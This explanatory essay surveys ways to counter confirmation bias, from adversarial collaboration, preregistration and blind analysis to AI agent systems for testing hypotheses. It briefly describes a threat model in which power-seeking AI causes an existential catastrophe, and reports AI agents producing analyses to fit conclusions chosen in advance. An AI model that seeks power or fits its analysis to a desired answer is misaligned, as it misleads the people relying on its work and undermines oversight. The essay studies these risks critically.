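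In 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a way to check whether someone understands an opposing view. He was responding to Paul Krugman's claim that liberals can explain conservative views better than conservatives can explain liberal ones. He suggested putting one impostor in a chat room with several sincere supporters of a position. Other supporters would question them all and vote on who was pretending. Caplan called this an ideological Turing test, after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass as a person in conversation.

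Charlotte Brand, Daniel Brady and Tom Stafford tried a written version with 1,200 people in the UK, 200 on each side of three divisive topics. Participants gave reasons for their own position and for the opposing one, and people who held the opposing position rated the reasons. A participant passed if opponents agreed with their argument for the opposing position at least as much as with arguments from people who held that position. The researchers found a high level of mutual understanding. Participants who passed were less likely to consider their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational, though the study cannot show whether understanding caused this.

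People do worse when they have to predict what opponents care about. In a 2012 study, Jesse Graham, Brian Nosek and Jonathan Haidt asked 2,212 people to complete a questionnaire on moral values, sometimes as themselves and sometimes as a typical liberal or conservative. Participants on both sides exaggerated the differences between liberals and conservatives, and liberals were the least accurate, which counts against Krugman's claim. Knowing an argument that opponents would accept is evidently easier than knowing how much it matters to them. Passing either test also doesn't show that someone has weighed the other side's evidence properly, because people can imitate a view they have never seriously considered.

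### Whether reasoning works better in groups

Steelmanning requires one person to argue both sides. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in 2011 that people are poorly suited to this, because reasoning evolved mainly to persuade others and to judge their arguments. Their argumentative theory predicts that people produce one-sided arguments with little effort but examine other people's arguments more carefully. Confirmation bias could then be useful in a discussion, where each person argues for one side and the others look for flaws in the argument.

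Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues tested the predicted difference in 2016. People solved reasoning problems, explained their answers, and then evaluated arguments that supposedly came from other participants. One was their own. More than half of those who did not notice this rejected it. They were more likely to reject it if it was invalid, so they were not simply opposing anything they thought came from someone else.

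Groups can also do much better than individuals on Wason's four-card task. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9% of people working alone chose the right cards, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. Some groups must have worked out the answer together, because if groups succeeded only when at least one member would have solved the problem alone, about 38% of groups of five and 43% of groups of six would have succeeded.

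Unlike the card task, political questions often have no correct answer that people can recognize once someone explains it, and a group may have nobody to argue the other side. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had small groups of liberals from one Colorado city and small groups of conservatives from another discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Participants' views became more extreme after they talked to people who mostly shared their politics. This is consistent with the argumentative theory, which predicts that discussion corrects bias only when people disagree. But people often discuss politics with those who agree with them, which limits how much discussion can help in practice.

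### Assigned advocates and real dissenters

A group without a dissenter can appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the majority. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared this role with sincere dissent. People who heard a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than those who heard a devil's advocate. Hearing a devil's advocate also tended to make people think of more support for the view they already held.

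In a 2002 experiment by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 201 employees and managers worked in groups of three and could request more information before making a decision. In some groups all three members initially favoured the same option, and in others one member disagreed. The researchers also told some groups to use a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to reduce groups' preference for information supporting the option they favoured, partly by making groups less confident.

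One reason for the difference may be that a sincere dissenter's arguments are evidence, and so is the fact that someone who considered the question disagreed. An assigned advocate would have objected whatever the facts were, so the objection itself isn't evidence either way. The advocate's arguments still deserve their usual weight, but listeners may find it easy to dismiss them because the advocate was told to object. Groups also can't always find a sincere dissenter, and people who dissent may become unpopular.

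A language model can play devil's advocate so that no one in the group has to risk their colleagues' goodwill. In 2024, Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues tested this with groups that made decisions using recommendations from another AI system. The devil's advocate challenged either that system's recommendation or the group's majority opinion. The researchers found some evidence that challenging the recommendation helped groups judge when to rely on the system. Participants usually did not find that the devil's advocate added much to their workload.

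People know that an AI advocate was told to disagree, which is a weakness it shares with any assigned advocate. When the advocate and the system it challenges are copies of one model, they are also likely to make the same mistakes. This may be why debates between copies did not reliably reduce the entrenchment that He and colleagues measured. Advocates can contribute more if they find new evidence. Most of Xiao and Yu's misled search agents became more accurate when told to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis. People who sincerely disagree can go further and design a test together, which researchers call adversarial collaboration.

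### Training people to notice the bias

All these methods depend on someone remembering to use them. Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015) tested whether a single training session could have a lasting effect. Participants either played a computer game in which they made biased judgments and received personal feedback, or watched an instructional video. One version of the training covered confirmation bias and two other biases, and another covered three different ones.

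Across the two versions, the games reduced measured bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced it by at least 19% at both times. Bias also fell on kinds of problems that the training had not covered. However, participants took the later tests as part of the same study, so they may have recognized what the questions were about.

Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested this with 290 graduate students who did not know that their bias was being measured. Some students played the game before a business case came up in their course, and others played it afterwards. The case, modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, described a racing team deciding whether to compete despite a history of engine failures. Those who had already played the game were 29% less likely to choose to race, which was the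 worse option. Their written answers suggested that they had been less one-sided in testing the idea that racing was safe.

This is the best evidence that training affects decisions outside the laboratory, but it covers one case, and the assignment to groups depended on timetables. In a 2021 review, Hans Korteling and colleagues found only 12 studies that measured whether the benefits of such training lasted or carried over to other settings, of which only one measured carry-over. They concluded that there was not yet enough evidence that training substantially improves decisions in real life.

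Other kinds of training have done less well. *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, a 2015 experiment with 154 Hungarian students, tested three-hour sessions that used analogies to teach them about ten biases, including overconfidence but not confirmation bias. Four weeks later, the students had improved only on problems involving statistical principles. The computer games may therefore have worked because of practice and feedback, and their success does not show that debiasing courses work in general.

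### Two ways to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe

People can argue both sides of a question and still start from a description that favours one answer, as in the dispute over whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. In a report circulated in 2021 and published in 2022, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed six things that would all have to happen by 2070 for power-seeking AI systems to cause an existential catastrophe. He gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

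| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that plan and act strategically at a high level | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Building systems that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look useful | 40% |
| Some of these systems do seek power, and cause great damage | 65% |
| Humanity permanently loses control as a result | 40% |
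| This loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these figures gives about 5%, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%. In a 2022 essay, the AI researcher Nate Soares instead treated catastrophe as the default and listed things that would all have to go right to avoid it. He put the risk above 90%.

Carlsmith and Soares disagree about the facts, but the form of each list can also bias the estimate. Suppose someone has little idea about any of the steps and gives each one a probability of 70%. If six things must all happen for a catastrophe, the risk is 0.7 to the sixth power, or about 12%. If six things must all go right to avoid one, the chance of safety is about 12% and the risk is about 88%. Longer lists strengthen the effect, and a writer can lengthen a list by splitting one step into two.

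Eliezer Yudkowsky has criticized long chains of this kind as the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is a 2015 forecast in which Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination, though that alone does not prove that 2% was wrong. But a candidate who survives the first few stages has probably shown strengths that make the later ones easier, so Silver should have given the later stages higher probabilities.

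The same objection applies to both lists about AI. If systems that avoid seeking power are very hard to build, the later steps towards catastrophe also become more likely, and ignoring this leads people to underestimate the risk. But a society competent enough to get one safeguard right is also more likely to get the next one right, and ignoring that leads them to overestimate it. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one takes full account of the steps before it.

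People can check an estimate by making both lists before settling on it, much as Sieck and colleagues asked people to judge each answer separately. The person who gave every step 70% would get a 12% chance of catastrophe from one list and a 12% chance of safety from the other. These should add up to 100%, but they total only 24%, so some of the 70% figures must be wrong. The person then has to recheck which steps the evidence supports.

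## Deciding in advance what would count against a hypothesis

People usually start arguing against their own opinion after they have formed it and seen some evidence. By then, a resourceful person can often find a way to reconcile the evidence with the opinion. This is harder for someone who has said beforehand which results would count against the opinion.

### Popper's demand that a theory forbid something

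The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1934 that a scientific theory must rule out some observations. He later gave the example of a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who sacrifices his life trying to save the child. The psychologist Alfred Adler's theory could explain both acts by saying that each man felt inferior and needed to prove that he dared to do what he did. Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, predicted that starlight passing the edge of the Sun would bend by about 1.75 seconds of arc, twice as much as Newton's theory implied. Astronomers who photographed stars during the eclipse of 1919 could have found that Einstein was wrong.

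Bayes' rule gives a reason to prefer theories that take this risk. The probabilities that a theory gives to all the possible results must add up to 1, so a theory that allows every result equally can't make any one of them very probable. Suppose a measurement has ten possible results. A vague theory gives each a probability of 0.1. A precise theory gives 0.9 to one result and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other nine. The likelihood ratio is 9 in favour of the precise theory if the predicted result turns up, and 9 in favour of the vague theory if any other result does.

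Popper did not think that passing tests makes a theory more probable. Sjoberg (2017) explains in *Logical fallacies in animal model research* that Popper called a hypothesis "corroborated" if it had survived serious attempts to falsify it, and held only that people should not reject it without good reason. Under Bayes' rule, however, a theory becomes more probable when it passes a test that its rivals would probably have failed.

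A single failed prediction rarely refutes a theory, because the error may be in an auxiliary assumption or in the measurement. In 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos that seemed to have travelled faster than light, which relativity forbids. The main cause was a loose cable. Popper allowed for such cases by counting a theory as falsified only when researchers could reproduce the contrary effect.

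### Testing several hypotheses at once

The geologist Thomas Chamberlin warned in 1890 that researchers grow attached to their own explanation as a parent does to a child. He advised them to keep several working hypotheses in mind so that no single one became the favourite. In 1964, the biophysicist John Platt turned this advice into a routine that he called strong inference:

1. Think of several hypotheses that could explain the observation.
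2. Design an experiment in which each possible result would rule out at least one of them.
3. Run the experiment, then repeat the process with the hypotheses that remain.

Suppose an engineer thinks a batch of defects has one of three causes, and assigns a probability of 0.6 to a worn tool, 0.2 to low lubricant flow and 0.2 to faulty steel. The table shows how probable four findings would be under each cause.

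| Finding | Worn tool | Low lubricant flow | Faulty steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defective parts have scratches | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Most defects come late in the shift | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Defects continue after the engineer replaces the tool | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Another factory has no defects with the same steel | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The scratches fit all three causes equally well, so the likelihood ratio between any two is 1 and the engineer's probabilities should not change. If defects continue after a tool change, the probability of a worn tool falls from 60% to 14%, and the other two causes rise to 43% each. If another factory then has no trouble with the same steel, low lubricant flow rises to 69%. Two well-chosen tests have changed which cause is most likely, although they have not strictly ruled any out, since the new tool might also be worn.

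Platt thought that strong inference explained why molecular biology had advanced so quickly. William O'Donohue and Jeffrey Buchanan objected in 2001 that he had not shown that successful fields used this method. *What good is modeling?* (2026) mentions the related criticism that much scientific work does not involve rejecting hypotheses, and adds that some fields benefit more from exploratory studies.

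Exploration matters because strong inference can only choose among hypotheses someone has already thought of. Cang (2026), in *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, gave two AI models 12 rounds of simulated experiments to discover an equation. The true curve had a narrow peak that covered 7% of one variable's range, and the starting data missed it. In each round, the model could propose equations and had to choose two new points to measure.

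Points chosen at random would have landed in the peak region at least once in 82% of trials. Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured there in 19 of 32 trials, and GPT-6.1-Sol did so in one. The models' leading equations were smooth curves that gave nearly the same values in the peak region. GPT-6.1-Sol mostly measured where the curves differed, although the largest difference was typically smaller than the measurement noise. A simple rule of measuring at the middle of the widest gap between existing measurements reached the peak in every trial, but it had the advantage of being set up with the right variable to vary.

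Cang concludes that testing where current models disagree can steer research away from the unexpected. The evidence for this cause is only suggestive, because the AI models chose their own strategies and had other habits. For example, both preferred whole numbers, and Sonnet missed all nine peaks between whole numbers.

### Removing choices after the result

A good test can still mislead if people decide how to interpret it after seeing the result. Researchers have to choose which participants to exclude, what to measure and which statistical test to run. They usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that a result at least this extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. Someone who tries five independent analyses of data with no real effect has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of finding at least one significant result. With 20 analyses, the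 chance is 64%. Analyses of the same data are rarely independent, so the real figures are usually lower, but still above 5%. Trying analyses until one works is called p-hacking, and people can do it without realising.

AI agents make it easy to find an analysis that supports a conclusion chosen in advance. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same US health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no connection. Both succeeded with defensible methods. The results conflict less than they seem to. The first agent estimated a drop of 0.045 points on a depression scale for every 10 units of vitamin D. In the same units, the second agent's 95% confidence interval ran from a drop of 0.05 to a rise of 0.06, so it did not exclude the first agent's estimate.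 The second agent's estimate was less precise, and a careless reader could mistake it for evidence of no effect.

Several procedures prevent such choices by fixing a decision early or hiding information. All of them mainly keep bias out of how evidence is judged, but they block different ways it can enter.

| Procedure | Fixed or hidden | When | Bias it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | Hypotheses and analysis plan fixed | Before researchers see the data | Choosing the analysis that gives a welcome result |
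| Registered report | The plan and the journal's decision to publish fixed | Before researchers collect the data | The same, and publishing only welcome results |
| Blind analysis | The true result hidden | Until the analysis is final | Looking harder for errors in unwelcome results |
| Blinded observation | Each animal's treatment hidden | Until the observations are complete | Seeing or causing the expected behaviour |
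| Sequential unmasking | The features of a crime-scene trace fixed | Before the examiner sees the suspect's sample | Reading the trace so that it fits the suspect |

### Preregistration and registered reports

To preregister a study, researchers publicly post their hypotheses and methods before they collect or look at the data. This makes it harder to p-hack, or to present an unexpected finding as one they had predicted. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) traces an early version of this format to the mid-1970s, when Martin Johnson introduced it at the *European Journal of Parapsychology*.

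*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the registered reports. Part of this difference may reflect what the researchers chose to test, since many early registered reports repeated earlier studies whose results people already doubted. But 96% is hard to explain without some selection. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies would have to be large enough to detect a real effect 96% of the time, and psychology studies are often much smaller than that.

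The evidence for ordinary preregistration is weaker. Two other comparisons found a lower share of positive results in preregistered studies (64% against 79%, and 48% against 66%), but both included registered reports. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) excluded registered reports and matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 others on similar topics. It did not find a lower share of positive results or smaller effects in the preregistered studies, though they typically had larger samples.

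Preregistration may therefore do little by itself to prevent p-hacking. Researchers can write a vague plan or depart from it, and a journal can still reject a study because it found no effect. The comparison may also miss some benefit. Larger samples detect more real effects, so preregistered studies could have fewer false positives and more true ones, leaving the total number of positive results unchanged.

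*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers reviewed registered reports and ordinary articles on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as more rigorous and found no difference in novelty or creativity. The second finding is some evidence against the worry, held by some researchers, that fixing everything in advance makes research dull.

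### Preregistration when an AI model supplies the data

Preregistration protects best when the data do not exist yet. But a researcher who uses an existing language model to generate or classify data can run it many times in private, then preregister the version that worked. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that such choices are easy to exploit and hard to detect because repeating a run costs little. The paper proposes a template for recording the model, prompts and settings in advance. Bisht and colleagues go further and recommend a central repository for preregistering all AI-generated hypotheses.

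Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest running the final analysis on the next suitable model that a company releases. They tested this with 11 combinations of prompts and settings on two tasks where the true answer was known. In one, models had to identify AI-written reviews among scientific peer reviews from 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available. In the other, models judged which of two days of meals had fewer calories, and the second day had fewer about half the time. When a combination gave a false result on one model, it did not give one on the next model in 74% of cases for the reviews and 73% for the meals. The researchers then preregistered their own experiment. Six of seven combinations that had given a false result on the previous model did not give one on the new model.

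The new model may be only part of the reason that lucky results disappeared. In the meals task, a result counted as false if a model picked the second day in at least 53% of about 100 pairs. Random guessing would reach that level about 31% of the time, so around 69% of lucky results would disappear in any fresh test. Running the same prompts on new meals might have worked nearly as well.

An AI analyst can also fix its plan in stages. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided experiments into batches and required an agent to settle its analysis of each batch before seeing the outcomes. The agent could then use those outcomes to improve its analysis of later batches. The researchers tested 11 models on experiments with no real effect, where a valid method should report an effect 5% of the time. Agents that repeatedly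 searched the full data reported an effect 11.1% of the time, compared with 6.8% for agents that fixed each analysis in advance. The models' first analyses, chosen before they saw any results, found an effect 7.5% of the time. Fixing the plan therefore removed the additional false positives caused by searching, but some other source of error remained.

### Blind analysis and blinded observation

Physicists often need to find and correct equipment errors that they cannot fully plan for. In a blind analysis, they make these corrections without knowing how they affect the answer, so they cannot check unwelcome results more closely than welcome ones.

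In the early 1930s, Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, which he had to calculate from an angle in his apparatus. He asked a machinist to choose an angle near 340 degrees, and did not measure it exactly until he had finished the rest of his work. Teams now usually hide the result in software or change the data by a secret amount. For a measurement of the muon's magnetism announced in 2021, two people outside the team kept the exact frequency of a crucial clock secret until the analysis was ready. This method prevents physicists from stopping at a convenient answer, but it does not reveal an error that nobody thought to look for.

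In animal research, an observer's expectations can affect both how they score an animal and how the animal behaves. Born describes experiments in which Robert Rosenthal and colleagues gave students rats to train. They told some students that their rats had been bred to learn well and others that theirs had been bred to learn badly, although all the rats came from the same colony. Across five classes, the rats labeled good learners performed better. The students may have scored these rats generously, but they may also have handled them better. The labels must therefore be hidden from the trainers as well as the scorers, because hiding them only from the scorers would not prevent better handling.

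Ellen van Wilgenburg and Mark Elgar compared published studies of how ants recognise their nestmates. By Sjoberg's account, 73% of the studies without blinding reported a significant result that supported their hypothesis, compared with 21% of the double-blind studies. The researchers could not choose which studies used blinding, and the teams that used it may have differed in other ways too. Rosenthal's experiment is therefore better evidence that expectations affect results, but the survey suggests how much they may matter in published work.

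### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron used this case to test five fingerprint examiners. They gave each one a pair of prints that the same examiner had judged a match about five years earlier, but said it was the mistaken pair from the Mayfield case. Only one still called it a match, three said the prints did not match, and one could not decide.

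That story was an unusually strong hint. In another experiment, published the same year, Dror and Charlton gave six examiners more ordinary information, such as that a suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time. The examiners reversed four of 24 earlier decisions with this information and two of 24 without it. A difference this small could be due to chance, but the two reversals without the information show that examiners sometimes disagree with themselves even when they have no hint.

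DNA evidence can also leave room for judgement when a sample comes from several people. In one rape case, analysts who knew about the case concluded that a suspect could have contributed to a mixed sample. In 2011, Dror and Greg Hampikian gave the same mixture to 17 analysts who knew nothing about the case. Only one agreed, while 12 excluded the suspect and four found the evidence inconclusive. Differences between laboratories may explain some of the disagreement.

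Dan Krane and colleagues proposed sequential unmasking in 2008. An examiner studies the trace from the crime scene and records its features and quality before seeing the suspect's sample. This order stops examiners from finding a feature in a smudged print because they have just seen it in the suspect's print. In later versions, examiners may revise their first description but must record the change.

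Information about the case, such as a confession, can be real evidence that the suspect left the print. But the court will hear about the confession separately, so if it has already influenced the examiner, the court will count it twice. Hiding it from the examiner prevents this. The experiments support hiding irrelevant information, though they do not measure how many errors sequential unmasking prevents.

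### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence analysts usually cannot run experiments, so they have to compare hypotheses using whatever reports they have. Richards Heuer, a veteran of the CIA, developed the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses for this purpose and described it in a 1999 book. The analyst lists the hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows, then marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent (C) or inconsistent (I) with each hypothesis. The engineer's findings might look like this:

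| Finding | Worn tool | Low lubricant flow | Faulty steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratches | C | C | C |
| Defects late in the shift | C | C | C |
| Defects after a tool change | I | C | C |
| No defects elsewhere with the same steel | C | C | I |
| Evidence against | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Heuer told analysts to work across each row, to give little weight to evidence that fits every hypothesis, and to favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The method is meant to stop them from collecting evidence for a favourite hypothesis without checking whether it supports the others equally well.

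In this example the matrix points to the right cause, but it loses information. Defects late in the shift are possible under all three causes, so the engineer marks the whole row as consistent and sets it aside. But late defects are three times as probable with low lubricant flow as with either alternative. Taking that difference into account would have raised the probability of low flow from 69% to 87%. Counting marks can also mislead if two rows contain the same fact, as when two newspaper reports rely on one source.

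Controlled tests have found little benefit. In a 2008 experiment by Paul Lehner and colleagues, the method reduced confirmation bias only among people who had no professional experience as analysts. In a 2018 study, David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested it with 50 intelligence analysts. Those who used the method were no more accurate, and their probabilities were less consistent with one another. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly, and averaging the answers of several analysts, helped much more. A 2019 experiment by Martha Whitesmith found no significant reduction in confirmation bias.

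These studies used short, artificial problems, and some participants did not follow every step, so the method may work better for people who have practised it. But analysts still have to decide what counts as consistent, and bias can affect those decisions as easily as it affects an overall judgement.

### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, the two sides of a dispute agree on a method, often with the help of a neutral arbiter, and each says in advance which results would count against its view. Because both sides helped choose the method, the losing side finds it harder to reject afterwards. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the practice.

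In an early example, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez settled a dispute over whether people work harder towards goals they helped to set. Erez had found that they do, but Latham had found that they work just as hard towards goals set by others. The two ran joint experiments with Edwin Locke as arbiter and reported in 1988 that their results had differed mainly because of their instructions. Latham had explained the reasons for an assigned goal, whereas Erez had only told people what it was.

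Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stopped rising above an income of about $75,000, but Matthew Killingsworth found in 2021 that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They concluded in 2023 that happiness keeps rising with income for most people, and levels off only among roughly the least happy fifth.

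Large theories have been harder to settle. Supporters of two theories of consciousness, integrated information theory and global neuronal workspace theory, agreed on what each theory predicted for an experiment with 256 people. The results, published in 2025, contradicted important predictions of both, but neither side gave up its theory.

Collaborators have even less evidence to work from if no test can settle the question soon. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about an AI catastrophe and 11 sceptics. After eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate of the risk by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%.

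### How POPPER combines an AI agent's tests

Researchers have also built tests into the software around AI agents, partly because the agents often ignore evidence against their own ideas. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced POPPER, a system named after the philosopher. Its user supplies a hypothesis, such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", a substance that immune cells use as a signal. One agent works out a measurable consequence of the hypothesis and designs a test for it. This agent sees only descriptions of the data, so it can't choose a test based on its result. Another agent then runs the test and reports a p-value.

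POPPER needs to combine several tests without making false positives more likely. If it accepted a hypothesis whenever any of three independent tests had a p-value below 0.1, it would accept 27% of false hypotheses. It uses e-values instead. An e-value is never negative, and its average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis (the claim that there is no effect) is true. An e-value of 10 or more can therefore occur at most a tenth of the time under the null hypothesis, because otherwise these cases alone would bring the average above 1.

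Huang and colleagues convert each p-value with the formula

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. If κ is 0.5, this is simply 0.5 divided by the square root of p. The system multiplies the e-values as they arrive. Each has an average of at most 1 whatever the earlier results were, so the same is true of the product. The system can therefore stop as soon as the product reaches the threshold, which is 10 for an error rate of 10%.

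| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.625 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 0.0064 | 6.25 | 19.5 |

In this example, the second test's result counts against the hypothesis and lowers the product, but the third test raises it above 10. In the real run on ZAP70, the first test found nothing and the product fell to 0.5. The next test raised it to 2.67, another could not be completed, and the last raised it to 30.8.

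Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on three sets of hypotheses with a target error rate of 10%. It accepted between 8% and 10% of false hypotheses and between 58% and 64% of true ones. When it combined p-values by a standard method instead of using e-values, it accepted 17% to 31% of the false ones. Nine specialists in computational biology and related fields performed about as well as POPPER on one set but took almost ten times as long, although the group was too small to reveal a modest difference in performance. The guarantee on the error rate also depends on the agents running valid tests. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, POPPER accepted 78% of the false hypotheses in one set.

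### Whether rejecting a null hypothesis is falsification

When the POPPER system tests the hypothesis that ZAP70 affects interleukin-2, it tries to refute the null hypothesis that ZAP70 has no effect. If the evidence against the null is strong enough, the system accepts the researcher's hypothesis. Otherwise it leaves that hypothesis unvalidated, and no result can refute it. Karl Popper asked researchers to say what their own theory forbids, but this system can falsify only the null hypothesis.

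Refuting the null hypothesis supports the proposed idea only if other explanations are unlikely. Sjoberg points out that a significant result lets researchers reject the null hypothesis but doesn't show why it is false. Suppose a gene has no influence on interleukin-2, but both are more active in immune cells than elsewhere. They will then be correlated across tissues, so a test will reject the null hypothesis of no correlation, and collecting more data will increase POPPER's confidence in the wrong conclusion.

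The system therefore checks that each test is relevant to the main hypothesis. Without this check, the error rate on the interleukin-2 hypotheses rose from 8% to 34%. But the researchers created their false hypotheses by shuffling columns of data, which also destroys misleading correlations like the one between the gene and interleukin-2. The measured error rates do not show how often such correlations would lead POPPER to a wrong conclusion in real data. Fa and Culjak make the related criticism that POPPER has only reanalysed existing data. To find out whether a gene regulates something, researchers usually need to change the gene and see what happens.

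### What later systems add

*HypoForge* (Qian, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system confirmed 66% of true hypotheses, compared with 42% for POPPER. But the test contained only true hypotheses, so a program that confirmed everything would have scored 100%. HypoForge also learned from feedback that rewarded it for confirming them. POPPER may have scored lower simply because its standard of evidence is stricter.

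*EvoBelief* (2026) is closer to what Popper and Platt proposed. Its agents keep rival hypotheses and record what each one predicts before running a test, so the same result can support one hypothesis and count against another. All the measurements from one experiment count as a single test, so an agent can't treat one success as many.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ULTRADISCOVERY*, measured how much a similar routine helps. They placed agents in a simulated world and taught them a theory that worked at first but later began to fail. The agents could make up to 18 findings about how the world really worked. With a routine modelled on POPPER's, agents kept rival explanations and checked which ones their next test could refute. Across the five models that used it, the number of runs with no experimental change to the world fell from 18 of 39 to 5 of 39. But the agents made only about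 0.26 more findings on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking them to criticise their own notes from time to time helped about as much.

The agents had more trouble finding a new theory than giving up the old one. Across 11 models without the added routines, agents that had to work out their own concepts dropped the old theory's central assumption in 46% of runs on average, but none proposed the hidden property that explained the failures. Claude Fable 5.1, running in Anthropic's coding software, restated the problem in new variables in five of eight such runs but did not propose the hidden property either.
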